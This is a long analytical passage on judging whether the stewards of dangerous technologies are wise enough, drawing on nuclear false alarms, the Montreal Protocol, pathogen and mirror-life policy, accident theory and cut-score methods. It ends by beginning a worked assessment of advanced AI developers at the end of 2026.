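Near misses are more common than catastrophes, and people survive to study them. On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighter aircraft took off, as did the president's airborne command post for nuclear war, without the president aboard. Officers then checked the satellites and radars directly, saw no missiles, and ended the alert after about six minutes. A training exercise had got into the live warning system. The Air Force built a separate site for testing, but in June 1980 a faulty 46-cent chip caused more false alarms at the same headquarters.

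The second case occurred on 26 September 1983, when a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. A Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not trust the new system. Ground radar later confirmed that nothing was coming. The satellite system had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

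In 1979 a routine comparison with other sensors stopped the error. In 1983 more depended on who was on duty, and Petrov later said that some of his colleagues would have passed the warning on as real. But he had no authority to launch, and several people above him would also have had to believe the warning. An assessor should therefore ask how many safeguards were left when somebody caught the mistake, and whether they could all have failed for the same reason. Five independent checks that each miss one error in ten would together miss one in 100,000, but if the people doing them are all tired, frightened and looking at the same screen, five checks may catch few more errors than one.

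In a 2008 analysis of nuclear deterrence, the cryptographer Martin Hellman used the record of crises to estimate the yearly risk of an unplanned war growing out of a confrontation like the Cuban missile crisis. He multiplied four numbers to get the estimate.

| Step | Hellman's figure |
|---|---|
| Events that could start such a crisis | 3 in 50 years, or 6% a year |
| Chance that one of them leads to a crisis | 1 in 3 |
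| Chance that a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon | 10 to 50% |
| Chance that this use leads to full-scale war | 10 to 50% |

The first two steps give one crisis in 50 years, or 2 per cent a year. Multiplying by the low figures for the last two steps gives 0.02 per cent a year, and the high figures give 0.5 per cent. Over a century, that means a 2 to 39 per cent chance.

Both ends of this range are far below the 3.7 per cent that the clean record allows, so including near misses can make an estimate much more precise. But that precision comes partly from judgement, because the first two figures rest on a handful of events and the last two are educated guesses. Counting the tension of 1983 as a second crisis would double the result. Hellman also left out other routes to war, including a false alarm in calm times, so his figure covers only part of the risk. The record since 1945 cannot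 show which end of his range is right, because 81 years without a full-scale war had a 98 per cent chance at the low end and a 67 per cent chance at the high end.

Counts of near misses are also hard to compare. The Soviet Union kept Petrov's alarm secret, and the world learned of it only in the 1990s. A steward with a longer public list of near misses may only be more open about them, and the same applies to AI companies that now report incidents. An assessor learns more from what changed after each near miss and whether the same kind of error happened again.

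### Four records compared

The table puts the same questions to four groups of stewards. The questions correspond to four of the five functions of a wise steward.

| | Nuclear weapons | Ozone layer | Dangerous pathogens | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who foresaw the harm? | A physicist, 12 years before the first bomb | Two chemists, more than 40 years after the chemicals were invented | Biologists, from the 1970s | Scientists in 1992, and in detail in 2024 |
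| Who held back? | Very few of those able to build a bomb | Some governments early, the main producers late | Flu researchers, for a year | Several scientists who had hoped to create it, and some funders |
| What did they agree? | Limits on spread, testing and numbers, some of which have lapsed | A binding treaty that every state has joined | Mostly national rules, many tied to funding | Public statements and funding rules, with no binding global ban |
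| What errors did they correct? | Faults behind particular false alarms | Weak targets, and later some illegal production | Gaps in safety rules, often after an accident | Their own belief that the goal was worth pursuing |

The history of nuclear weapons shows that foresight achieves little by itself. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and tried to persuade other physicists to keep their results secret. He and Albert Einstein then warned President Roosevelt, and the United States responded by building the bomb first. According to Bostrom, the scientists justified their work by the danger of a German bomb but continued after Germany's defeat. Many of them later wanted international control of atomic energy, but by then governments were making the decisions. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after Hiroshima, and at the peak of the Cold War the world had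 about 70,000 warheads. Agreements did slow the spread of nuclear weapons, and only nine states have them today.

The warning about the ozone layer came late, but the response was much better. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons, which factories had been making since the 1930s, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. The United States banned most aerosol sprays containing them in 1978. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, which at first required only a 50 per cent cut in production. The members met regularly to review the science, and by 1992 they had agreed to end production in rich countries within four years. In 2018 researchers found that emissions of one banned chemical were rising again. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions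 fell soon afterwards.

The Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, is the clearest case of stewards noticing and correcting their own errors. But the problem was unusually manageable because a few large companies made most of the chemicals, they could develop substitutes, and the damage grew slowly enough to be measured before it became a disaster. A similar treaty might fail to control a technology that lacks these features.

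Laboratories that handle dangerous germs have had accidents, so their risk can be estimated, not just bounded. In 1978 smallpox infected Janet Parker, a photographer who worked above a laboratory at the University of Birmingham, and she became the last person known to die of the disease. In 2004 the SARS virus escaped from a laboratory in Beijing, infecting nine people and killing one. Neither leak caused a pandemic, and both led to stricter controls.

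Rules on deliberately making germs more dangerous have taken longer. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, notes that most of the kinds of experiment the United States stopped funding in 2026 had already appeared in the Fink Report, a 2004 American study. After the report, two teams altered bird flu so that it could spread between mammals. Flu researchers then paused such work for a year from January 2012, and the American government suspended funding for some of it from 2014 to 2017.

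The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for seven kinds of "dangerous gain-of-function" research, such as making a germ spread more easily. Scientists judge for themselves whether their work falls under the ban, and an independent body may audit up to a quarter of the cases in which they say it does not. If a project accidentally falls under the ban, its leader must stop and report it within 24 hours. Failing to recognise and report this can lead to the loss of federal funding for up to five years. These are good conditions for catching errors, since the penalty for hiding a mistake is greater than for admitting it.

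The policy has a large gap because it mainly controls federal money and the institutions that receive it. According to its first footnote, stopping all such research would take further legislation. Its wording may also be too loose. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who wanted tighter regulation fear that vague language will make the rules less clear. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports concern that limiting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. If so, a cautious rule would reduce one risk but increase another, and nobody has yet measured either effect.

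### Mirror life, before the first organism

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Living things use left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars almost exclusively. Mirror life would be an organism with all these molecules reversed. Immune systems, most antibiotics and the viruses that attack bacteria recognise their targets by shape, so a mirror bacterium might escape all of them, infect people, animals and plants, and spread unchecked. Vaccines and new drugs might protect some people, but WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) describes protecting every species at risk as probably impossible.

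*Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) describes a 1992 warning by a group of scientists that mirror organisms would have built-in immunity to attack from normal life. As with the bomb, the early warning had little effect, and funders paid for the work anyway. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a team that hoped to design, build and "safely deploy" mirror cells, and Chinese and European funders supported related work.

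In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries published a warning in *Science*, with a 299-page technical report. They concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms, even with built-in safety features, unless compelling evidence emerged that the organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several of them had regarded mirror life as a long-term goal until their own analysis changed their minds. Here the people best placed to build the technology foresaw the harm, admitted their error and held back before anything had gone wrong, which Szilard's colleagues did not do.

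By late 2026 many institutions had followed them. UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a worldwide moratorium, and several American funders ruled out paying for work aimed at mirror life. In March the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* recommended a global forum to define red lines. The American policy of July bars funding for the creation of mirror organisms, though only in a footnote. Scientists and policymakers met in Singapore at the end of September. There is still no binding global ban, and many of the restrictions do not cover privately funded work.

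Nobody is known to be trying to build a mirror organism. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026), published in November, puts its possible arrival ten to thirty years away. Meanwhile, researchers are learning to make larger mirror molecules, and in 2026 a team at the University of Minnesota assembled an ordinary synthetic cell from non-living parts that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. Biologists worry about these two lines of work being combined. Amodei has argued that a sufficiently powerful AI could greatly shorten the time needed to do so.

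These stewards have given up little so far by showing restraint, which limits what an assessor can conclude from their record. Mirror life offers few benefits, no company would lose a product by giving it up, and no rival is known to be close. The decision about the mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machine with which cells make proteins, is harder. It could help to manufacture drugs that last longer in the body, but it would also remove a major obstacle to a mirror cell. Some scientists think nobody should make one, while others want it for production outside cells. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told Ireland that he would prefer nobody to make one, but could accept it if nobody ever put it into a cell. An assessor will learn more about these stewards from what they do about the ribosome than from their promise not to build a bacterium.

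The danger is still partly untested. Computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria, but the evidence that immune systems would miss the bacteria is weaker. Fady's centre has proposed experiments that could test this without bringing anyone closer to making a mirror organism. Good stewards would fund these experiments soon. If the results showed that the fear was exaggerated, stewards could drop restrictions that hold back useful medicines, and if the results supported it, holdouts would be easier to persuade.

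### Must some systems fail?

Accident researchers disagree about what a good record shows about the handling of the most dangerous technologies. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that have both complex interactions and tight coupling. In complex interactions, small faults combine in ways that nobody foresaw and operators cannot understand in time. In tightly coupled systems, one failure leads quickly to the next, with no slack to stop it. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck, an indicator light was misleading, and operators misread the situation and cut the cooling water. Together, these faults destroyed the core.

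Perrow thought extra safety devices could make a system less safe by adding complexity. The false alarm of 1979 fits his argument well, because it came from an exercise meant to prepare people for a real attack. He advised societies to abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power, and to restrict some other technologies, including research on DNA.

At about the same time, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that failed far less often than Perrow's theory would predict. These included air traffic control, a nuclear power station and aircraft carriers. On a carrier's flight deck, crews, many of them barely out of their teens, land jets minutes apart on a moving ship. The researchers found overlapping checks, constant training, and a willingness to let whoever knew most take charge in an emergency, whatever their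 rank. Even the most junior sailor could stop a landing. In one well-known story, a seaman reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where an engine might suck it in. The officers sent aircraft that were already in the air to land elsewhere until the crew found the tool, and they commended the seaman the next day.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He had expected the high-reliability school to do better, since the military had money, discipline and strong reasons to avoid an accident, but he found many dangerous incidents that supported Perrow. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth shot at an intruder climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring made the wrong alarm sound, and pilots ran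 to fighters armed with nuclear weapons, believing that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway with his lights flashing to stop them.

Scott Sagan also found that officers sometimes covered up mistakes or blamed whoever was nearest, so the organisation learned less than the high-reliability school would predict. But none of the incidents he studied ended in an accidental nuclear explosion or a war. Supporters of the high-reliability school can say that the safeguards worked, while Perrow's supporters can say that luck has prevented a disaster so far. There have been too few crises to tell which side is right using the rule of three.

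Each theory has good evidence in some settings. Air traffic controllers handle millions of flights a year, so a low accident rate there cannot be luck, and the practices behind it deserve study. Aircraft carrier crews do lose people and aircraft, and they learn from those losses. Both kinds of organization practice often, get quick feedback, and can survive a mistake. Perrow's warning is most persuasive where these conditions are missing. But his theory is hard to disprove, because nobody can say how long a complex, tightly coupled system would have to run safely to show that he was wrong.

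For most technologies, then, an assessor should look for the habits that La Porte and his colleagues found, and ask how often the steward gets to practise them on failures it can survive. A pathogen laboratory can practise on spills and inspection findings, but a laboratory creating a mirror organism would have no such practice. Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, summarising a report by the research organisation RAND, warns that there are few reliable early signs and that containment could become impossible with the first successful experiment. Even an organisation run as well as a carrier's flight deck would have no failures to learn from until it was too late, so the remaining option is to follow Perrow's advice and not build the organism.

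## Setting a pass mark

Regulators will rarely face a case as clear as mirror life. More often, a laboratory with decent scores, a few near misses and a new director will apply for a licence, and the regulator will have to grant or refuse it. Specialists in educational testing call a pass mark a cut score and have argued for decades about how to choose one.

### Working back from a risk target

The most direct way to set a pass mark is to start from the risk target and work out how good a steward must be to meet it. Suppose a government licenses 100 laboratories to work on dangerous germs, and wants to keep the chance that any of them causes a global catastrophe below 1 in 1,000 per century. Each laboratory may then run a risk of about 1 in 10 million a year. Suppose also that each laboratory makes ten serious slips a year, and that one slip in 1,000 would lead to catastrophe if nobody caught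 it. With no checks, a laboratory's yearly risk would be 1 in 100. To get that down to 1 in 10 million, its staff can miss no more than one slip in 100,000.

No inspector could confirm that figure directly, because by the rule of three it would take 300,000 planted faults, with none missed, to be reasonably sure. Testing is manageable if the laboratory has three independent checks. Each may then miss one slip in 46, and about 140 planted faults would be enough to test it. But the checks must really be independent. If one slip in 1,000 gets past all three for the same reason, perhaps because nobody on the staff believes a certain germ can spread through the air, the laboratory is 100 times as dangerous as the target allows.

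This method produces a pass mark in which every number is justified, but only for noticing and correcting error. The pass marks for a wise steward's other functions have to be set another way, because nobody knows, for example, how much a laboratory's risk falls when its director listens more carefully to the neighbours.

### Asking experts about a borderline steward

Many professional examiners rely on experts' judgement to set pass marks. In the Angoff method, named after the American testing specialist William Angoff, judges imagine a candidate who is only just good enough and estimate that candidate's chance of getting each question right. The sum of these chances is the pass mark. In an example from Shepard's *Standard Setting Issues and Methods*, a judge thinks such a candidate has an 80 per cent chance on each of ten questions, so the pass mark is 8.

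The table applies the method to an invented test for laboratories, with one exercise for each function and three judges.

| Exercise | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts the fault behind a simulated leak | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Changes a plan after a sound objection from neighbours | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Stops an experiment when its own stopping condition is met | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
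| Admits inspectors who arrive unannounced | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Reports a planted fault within a day | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Pass mark out of 5 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 3.3 |

The average is 3.8, so a laboratory would have to pass four exercises. The judges differ by a whole exercise, and more training might not make them agree. Zieky and Perie, in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, say there is no "true" mark for a perfect panel to discover. They suggest using 10 to 15 judges, who explain their reasons to one another and may then change their estimates.

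The psychologist Gene Glass thought such numbers gave a false impression of precision. In *Standards and Criteria* (1976), he compares two questions from the same reading test, which ask seven-year-olds to pick out a word they hear. While 88 per cent picked out "girl", only 56 per cent picked out "firm". A pass mark of eight out of ten would be lenient for questions like the first and harsh for questions like the second. Similarly, how hard it is to find a planted fault depends on how well the assessor hid it.

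Judges also have no experience of barely adequate stewards of a technology that could end civilisation, whereas teachers have met hundreds of borderline pupils. Zieky and Perie advise checking judges' estimates against the results of real candidates. An assessor could do this by running the exercises in a few hundred laboratories that handle ordinary germs and seeing which scores go with good safety records.

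### Readiness checklists

A checklist covers what a steward has put in place, so nobody has to estimate a probability. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a well-developed one for countries that want nuclear power. Its *Milestones in the Development of a National Infrastructure for Nuclear Power* (2024) lists 19 issues, including nuclear law, an independent regulator, trained staff, the electricity grid, emergency plans and radioactive waste. A country works on all of them in three phases, which should leave it ready first to make an informed commitment to nuclear power, then to negotiate a contract for a plant, and finally to operate one. This usually takes at least 10 to 15 years. The IAEA warns that neglecting any one issue can cause costly delays or make the project fail, so a country can't make up for a weak regulator with an excellent grid.

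The IAEA's *Integrated Nuclear Infrastructure Review (INIR)* describes how experts judge a country's progress. The country first assesses itself, stating whether each issue still needs significant, minor or no action. A team of about ten experts then reviews the evidence, interviews officials and makes recommendations, and a follow-up mission comes 18 to 30 months later. By 2021 the IAEA had carried out 30 missions to 21 countries. Some countries claimed to understand the safety standards without describing anything they had done to learn them. Others cited a law as proof that they had met a condition, although a country that has created a regulator by law may still need to recruit and train its inspectors.

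A country does not need the IAEA's approval to start a nuclear programme. The agency reviews only countries that ask, and its *Infrastructure development* calls launching a programme the sovereign decision of every country. World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on Saudi Arabia's nuclear infrastructure*, published after an IAEA mission there, noted that a state may choose whether to act on the recommendations. It is also too early to tell how well the checklist predicts safe operation, because the United Arab Emirates and Belarus, which both used it, have run reactors only since 2020.

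In 2017 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky drew up a graded checklist, *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, for projects that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Each of the six dimensions has token, improving and adequate levels, and some also have an excellent level.

| Dimension | Token | Adequate |
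|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Nobody in control opposes the very idea of alignment | The whole leadership, including the board, understands the danger |
| Closure | Staff may keep a discovery secret, at some personal cost | Everyone agrees with secrecy, and only those who need information get it |
| Operational security | Strangers can't wander through the building | Major governments can't quietly steal the code without unusual effort |
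| Commitment to the common good | Nobody openly praises dictatorship with themselves in charge | Leaders put not destroying humanity ahead of doing what seems good to them |
| Alignment mindset | Some leaders vaguely grasp that AI won't simply obey them | A technical lead who can invent deep safety measures has almost unlimited influence |
| Resources | Enough money, talent and computing power to attract more | A two-year lead over everyone else |

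Yudkowsky gives a merged project the weaker of the two original projects' levels, because a company that screens all its staff loses that protection when it joins one that doesn't. At the time, he knew of no project that was close to adequate.

His levels depend on how he expected the danger to arise. He expected a project to spend at least a year with an AGI that could destroy the world if somebody removed its safeguards, but that the project could not yet safely use to stop others from building one. A single theft during that time could be fatal, so he demanded secrecy and a long lead. Someone who expects many competing systems to improve gradually might want less secrecy and more outside inspection, and would need a different checklist.

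### Waiting for agreement

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* proposed a pass mark based on agreement. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks) until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, as well as "strong public buy-in". By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, the signatories included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and major public figures from both left and right.

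The first condition is about whether the developers can do the job, and the second is about whether the people at risk have accepted it. The second condition gives the public a say, which risk calculations and expert panels do not. But the statement gives no numbers for "broad" or "strong", and a very broad consensus may not mean a low risk. Suppose 95 experts out of 100 put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, and the other five put it at 1 in 10. Most people would call that a consensus, yet the average estimate is about 50 times the majority's figure. An assessor should therefore ask experts for probabilities as well as a yes or no, and find out why the minority disagrees.

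Scientists had already tried this kind of mark for gene editing. The National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing*, a statement from an international summit in 2015, called it irresponsible to make clinical use of edits that children would inherit until researchers had resolved the safety issues and there was "broad societal consensus". On the eve of the second summit, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) recalled the 2015 conditions. They were clear enough for other scientists to say at once that He had not met them, but nobody had stopped him.

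*New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, collects arguments about the superintelligence statement. One reader doubted that any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met conditions like the statement's. That is a good reason not to demand consensus for phones, but a technology that might kill everyone can reasonably face a stricter standard. The reader also feared that the conditions would become an excuse to block AI more or less permanently. Opponents could indeed withhold their agreement whatever the evidence, and they would be more credible if they said in advance what would change their minds.

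### Enough wisdom to improve

A less demanding standard is enough wisdom to stop, correct mistakes and keep improving. In *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion*, Leong imagines people and AI systems, perhaps in several cooperating organisations, using the wisdom they have to gain more. Wiser people are better at telling good advice from bad and at noticing which assumptions to question, so each gain makes the next one easier. He thinks starting this process takes some minimum of wisdom, but that the minimum may not be high and may mostly mean not being too ideological to change course. His essay is an outline and offers no test for that minimum.

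Proposals for a long period of reflection have a similar aim. In the online discussion of Yudkowsky's checklist, his colleague Rob Bensinger quotes a 2017 strategy from their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It recommends a stable period in which people can improve their judgement before they make irreversible decisions about the long-term future. Under this strategy, people don't yet need to be wise enough to choose the best future, but they must first end the immediate danger, so they need enough wisdom to survive until the reflection begins.

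How much improvement is enough depends on the starting risk. If the yearly risk shrinks at a constant rate, the risks over all future years add up to today's risk divided by that rate. A steward who starts at 0.1 per cent a year and cuts that risk by 2 per cent each year has about a 5 per cent chance of ever causing a catastrophe. One who starts at 1 per cent and improves at the same rate has a 39 per cent chance, and would need to cut the yearly risk by 20 per cent each year to lower that chance to 5 per cent. The minimum therefore combines present safety with speed of learning, and a steward who is weak on one needs more of the other.

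Glass reached a similar standard for schools. He thought that nobody could say how good was good enough, but that anyone could recognise an improvement. That may be all parents need to know about a school, but it isn't enough for a dangerous technology, because even the steward with a 39 per cent chance of catastrophe would show an improvement at every annual review before a catastrophe.

### Why an average can hide a fatal weakness

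An assessor with five scores has to decide how to combine them. Zieky and Perie describe a pupil who needs 26 in geometry and 30 in algebra, and scores 20 and 36. The total is the required 56, so the pupil passes if a strong subject can make up for a weak one, but fails if each subject has its own pass mark. They think letting subjects compensate makes sense for much school work. Letting stewards make up for a weak score in the same way can go badly wrong.

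Suppose a score of 2 on a function means a 1 in 100 chance each year that its failure leads to catastrophe, a score of 3 means 1 in 1,000, and so on.

| | Steward A | Steward B |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeing harm | 5 | 4 |
| Weighing everyone affected | 5 | 4 |
| Holding back when warranted | 2 | 4 |
| Acting together | 5 | 4 |
| Noticing and correcting error | 5 | 4 |
| Average score | 4.4 | 4.0 |
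| Total risk per year | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Risk over a century | 64% | 5% |

A pass mark of 4.2 on the average would license A and reject B, although A is 13 times as likely to cause a catastrophe within a century. If A raised its four good scores from 5 to 9, its average would rise to 7.6, but its yearly risk would still be 1 in 100. Requiring at least 4 on every function would correctly reject A and license B. The Global Health Security Index's weighted total hid a weakness of the United States in the same way.

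Separate minimums have drawbacks too. Zieky and Perie point out that passing then depends on the least reliable score. If an adequate steward has a 95 per cent chance of passing each of five parts, it has only a 77 per cent chance of passing them all. Longer tests of each function would help, and so would letting a steward retake a failed part with new exercises. The assessor also has to make each minimum stricter than the overall limit, because the risks add up. B runs a risk of 1 in 10,000 on each function and five times that in total.

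### False passes, false fails and expiry dates

Raising the mark reduces false passes, in which an inadequate steward gets through, but increases false fails, in which an adequate one doesn't. For airline pilots, as Zieky and Perie say, a false pass is clearly worse. Glass puts the choice in a formula used in decision theory. If a false fail costs α and a false pass costs β, the examiner should choose the mark that minimises

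(α × share of false fails + β × share of false passes) ÷ share of correct results.

Given the same two harms, α and β, an assessor should pass a single steward only if the chance that the steward is inadequate is below α/(α + β). If a false pass does 1,000 times as much harm as a false fail, the assessor needs to be about 99.9 per cent sure that the steward is adequate.

That is difficult when good stewards are rare. Suppose only 10 of 100 applicants are adequate, and a test is right nine times out of ten for both adequate and inadequate applicants. It will pass 9 of each. The assessor would need five independent, equally accurate tests to be 99.9 per cent sure that someone who passed them all was adequate, but those tests would reject about four in ten adequate applicants. Those rejections matter if they delay a vaccine or a defence against asteroids.

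Even a well-chosen pass mark needs a safety margin. A steward whose true level is exactly at the mark should pass about half the time, which may be acceptable in a school exam. Suppose 70 points is adequate and random error has a standard deviation of 5 points. Requiring 85 would cut the chance of passing to about 1 in 740 for a steward whose true level was 70, but a steward whose true level was 85 would fail half the time.

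The margin also shrinks if the technology becomes more dangerous. A steward who is ten times as safe as necessary will use up that margin in 3.3 years if the danger doubles every year, and in ten months if it doubles every three months. At the faster rate, the IAEA's interval of 18 to 30 months between visits would be too long. Stewards can also fall behind with a familiar technology. South Africa had been running two reactors since 1985 when an IAEA mission in 2013 found that it needed to amend its nuclear law, strengthen its regulation and plan better for staffing. A pass should therefore have an expiry date, and a merger, a change of leadership or a much more powerful product should end it early.

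### Who judges, and how stewards adapt

Very few people may be able to apply Yudkowsky's checklist. He believed that people with only ordinary caution might not recognise the deeper caution that AGI requires. He wrote that setting up a project with the right mindset therefore "has to go through trusting me or Nate Soares", a colleague, though he did not entirely rule out a project under another researcher, Paul Christiano. Even if he was right that the skill was rare, governments and rival companies have no way to check a pass mark that only two or three people can apply, and are unlikely to accept it.

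Leong's argument has a similar difficulty, because it takes some wisdom to tell who is wise. Planted faults and scored forecasts partly avoid it, since a judge needn't be wiser than the steward to see that the steward missed a fault. Other functions need human judges, and Zieky and Perie warn that equally qualified panels will set different marks. Choosing the panel is therefore partly a political decision. In Zieky and Perie's procedure, experts propose a provisional mark, and authorised policymakers adjust and adopt it. For a dangerous technology, the panel should include people who bear the risk and exclude anyone who profits from the licence.

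Stewards will also adapt to the test. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target. The countries that cited laws in place of trained inspectors did so even though the IAEA had no power to refuse them a reactor. A company with billions of dollars at stake would try harder to pass. If it can gain ten points by spending $20 million on better inspectors or $1 million on coaching its staff for the exercises, it will probably choose the coaching. Assessors can make coaching less useful by keeping the exercises secret and changing them often. They should also check every few years whether high scorers still have fewer real faults than low scorers, and replace the test if they don't.

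### Whether any mark can be specified

Glass thought the search for a minimum was a mistake. He argued that plenty of good parents would fall below any reading level said to be necessary for parenting, and he said the same of typing speed for secretaries. He concluded that every method of setting a mark was either openly arbitrary or started from arbitrary premises.

Shepard reports that the most common reply came from the testing specialist James Popham, who argued that a standard can depend on judgement without being capricious. Others replied that a flawed standard is better than none. Shepard accepts this only where somebody will make a pass-or-fail decision anyway and the benefits outweigh the errors. Dangerous technologies usually meet the first condition, because somebody will decide whether to open the laboratory and will apply some pass mark even if nobody has stated one.

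Glass described a new standard that did harm. In 1975 a school district in Florida adopted a stricter definition of "mentally retarded", the term then in use, without working out how many pupils it would affect. Many moved into ordinary classes whose teachers had no training or materials for them, and after a chaotic month the district went back to the old definition. Glass recommended making small changes and watching the results. Regulators can follow this advice while mistakes are still small, by trying a pass mark on low-risk work first. Where one mistake could be fatal, they would have to start with a strict mark and loosen it as evidence came in.

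The objection from unknown technologies is harder to answer, because nobody can list the preparations needed for an invention nobody has imagined. Even for AGI, some people think it is too early to list them. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI*, by a physicist who used to work at an engineering firm, calls writing engineering-style specifications now a waste of time. History doesn't supply a general pass mark either, since the thresholds that Shin and colleagues found describe how states grew, not what kept them safe. The IAEA's checklist is possible because engineers have decades of experience with reactors, and many countries new to nuclear power choose designs that another country has already licensed.

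This is a strong argument against a single mark for all future technology, but a regulator can set marks one technology at a time, and one step at a time within each technology. The conditions for gene editing covered only clinical use of edits that children would inherit, and let other research continue. Similarly, a laboratory might qualify to study a molecule without qualifying to put it in a living cell. If an invention's dangers are still unknown, the first mark could cover only whether the steward can investigate them safely.

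Another objection is that wisdom is not a single quantity, so no point on a scale can separate enough from too little. Setting a separate minimum for each function avoids the need for a single scale, but each boundary remains blurred. Shepard notes that people just above and just below a mark are almost indistinguishable, while a good test can separate those well above it from those well below. Regulators could therefore use three zones, as HSE does for risk. They would refuse clearly inadequate stewards, license clearly adequate ones, and put the rest through further tests or limit them to less dangerous work. A mark can have exceptions, such as Glass's good parents who read badly, and still be useful as long as false passes stay rare enough to meet the risk target.

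People will also disagree about how much worse a false pass is than a false fail, which is a question of values that no test can settle. But they may still reach the same decision. Suppose one party thinks a false pass is 100 times as bad and another thinks it is 10,000 times as bad. The first would license a steward only if at least 99 per cent sure that it was adequate, and the second only if at least 99.99 per cent sure. If the evidence makes them both 80 per cent sure, both should refuse. Their difference in values would change the decision only if they were between 99 and 99.99 per cent sure. Someone who thinks a false pass is no worse than a false fail would still object to the refusal, as would anyone who reads the evidence differently.

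### "Not wise enough" as a route to power

A pass mark gives power to whoever applies it. From the 1890s, southern American states used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting. Local officials could choose hard questions and mark the answers as they liked. Several states also exempted men whose grandfathers had been able to vote, and nearly all of these men were white. Congress suspended the tests in much of the South in 1965. A government or company could similarly keep a technology from its rivals by judging them "not wise enough", while using it freely itself.

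The danger is greatest when one body has the final say. In Yudkowsky's scenario, whoever controls the first AGI can veto every later use of AGI, so a flaw in their values could permanently ruin the future. He advised against trying to create a single worldwide project because he saw no way to make its leaders trustworthy.

The policy analyst Dean Ball raised a related objection to the superintelligence statement. As Zvi Mowshowitz summarises it, enforcing the ban would take a global organisation with almost unchecked power, which would be worse. Tegmark replied that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that limits on child labour are far easier to put into practice. Another critic pointed out that governments already ban unsafe technologies without centralising power. How much power enforcement takes depends on the technology.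 Inspecting a few large factories takes much less power than the policing and global governance that Bostrom thinks a world without chokepoints might need.

Lawmakers can also write the rules so that no steward benefits when another fails. The scientists who warned about mirror life asked everyone, including themselves, not to create it. By contrast, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five states as nuclear powers and bars its other members from having the weapons. Many of those members complain that the five have not disarmed as agreed. A steward that fails should be told exactly what it has to change and be able to appeal to different judges. Any restriction on it should lapse unless officials renew it and publish their reasons. Any agency with a veto over everyone else should have to meet a higher mark than the stewards it judges, because no higher authority can correct its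 mistakes.

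## A worked assessment: advanced AI at the end of 2026

Advanced AI differs from mirror life in most of the ways that matter to an assessor. It already exists, its makers expect enormous profits from it, and several of those makers are only months apart in capability. The evidence up to 5 December 2026 is enough to work through the whole procedure once, from risk target to pass mark, although an assessor has to assume some of the numbers.

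### Target and demand

Suppose the target for AI is at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the ten years from 2027. This assumed figure is ten years' worth of HSE's upper limit for the public, 1 in 10,000 a year, which is the loosest of the regulators' rules. The target limits total risk instead of yearly risk because the arrival of advanced AI may be a transition.

Amodei wrote in November that good choices could make the risks "very small", in a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but that target has no number. The Indian Express article *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, which is over 100 times the assumed target.

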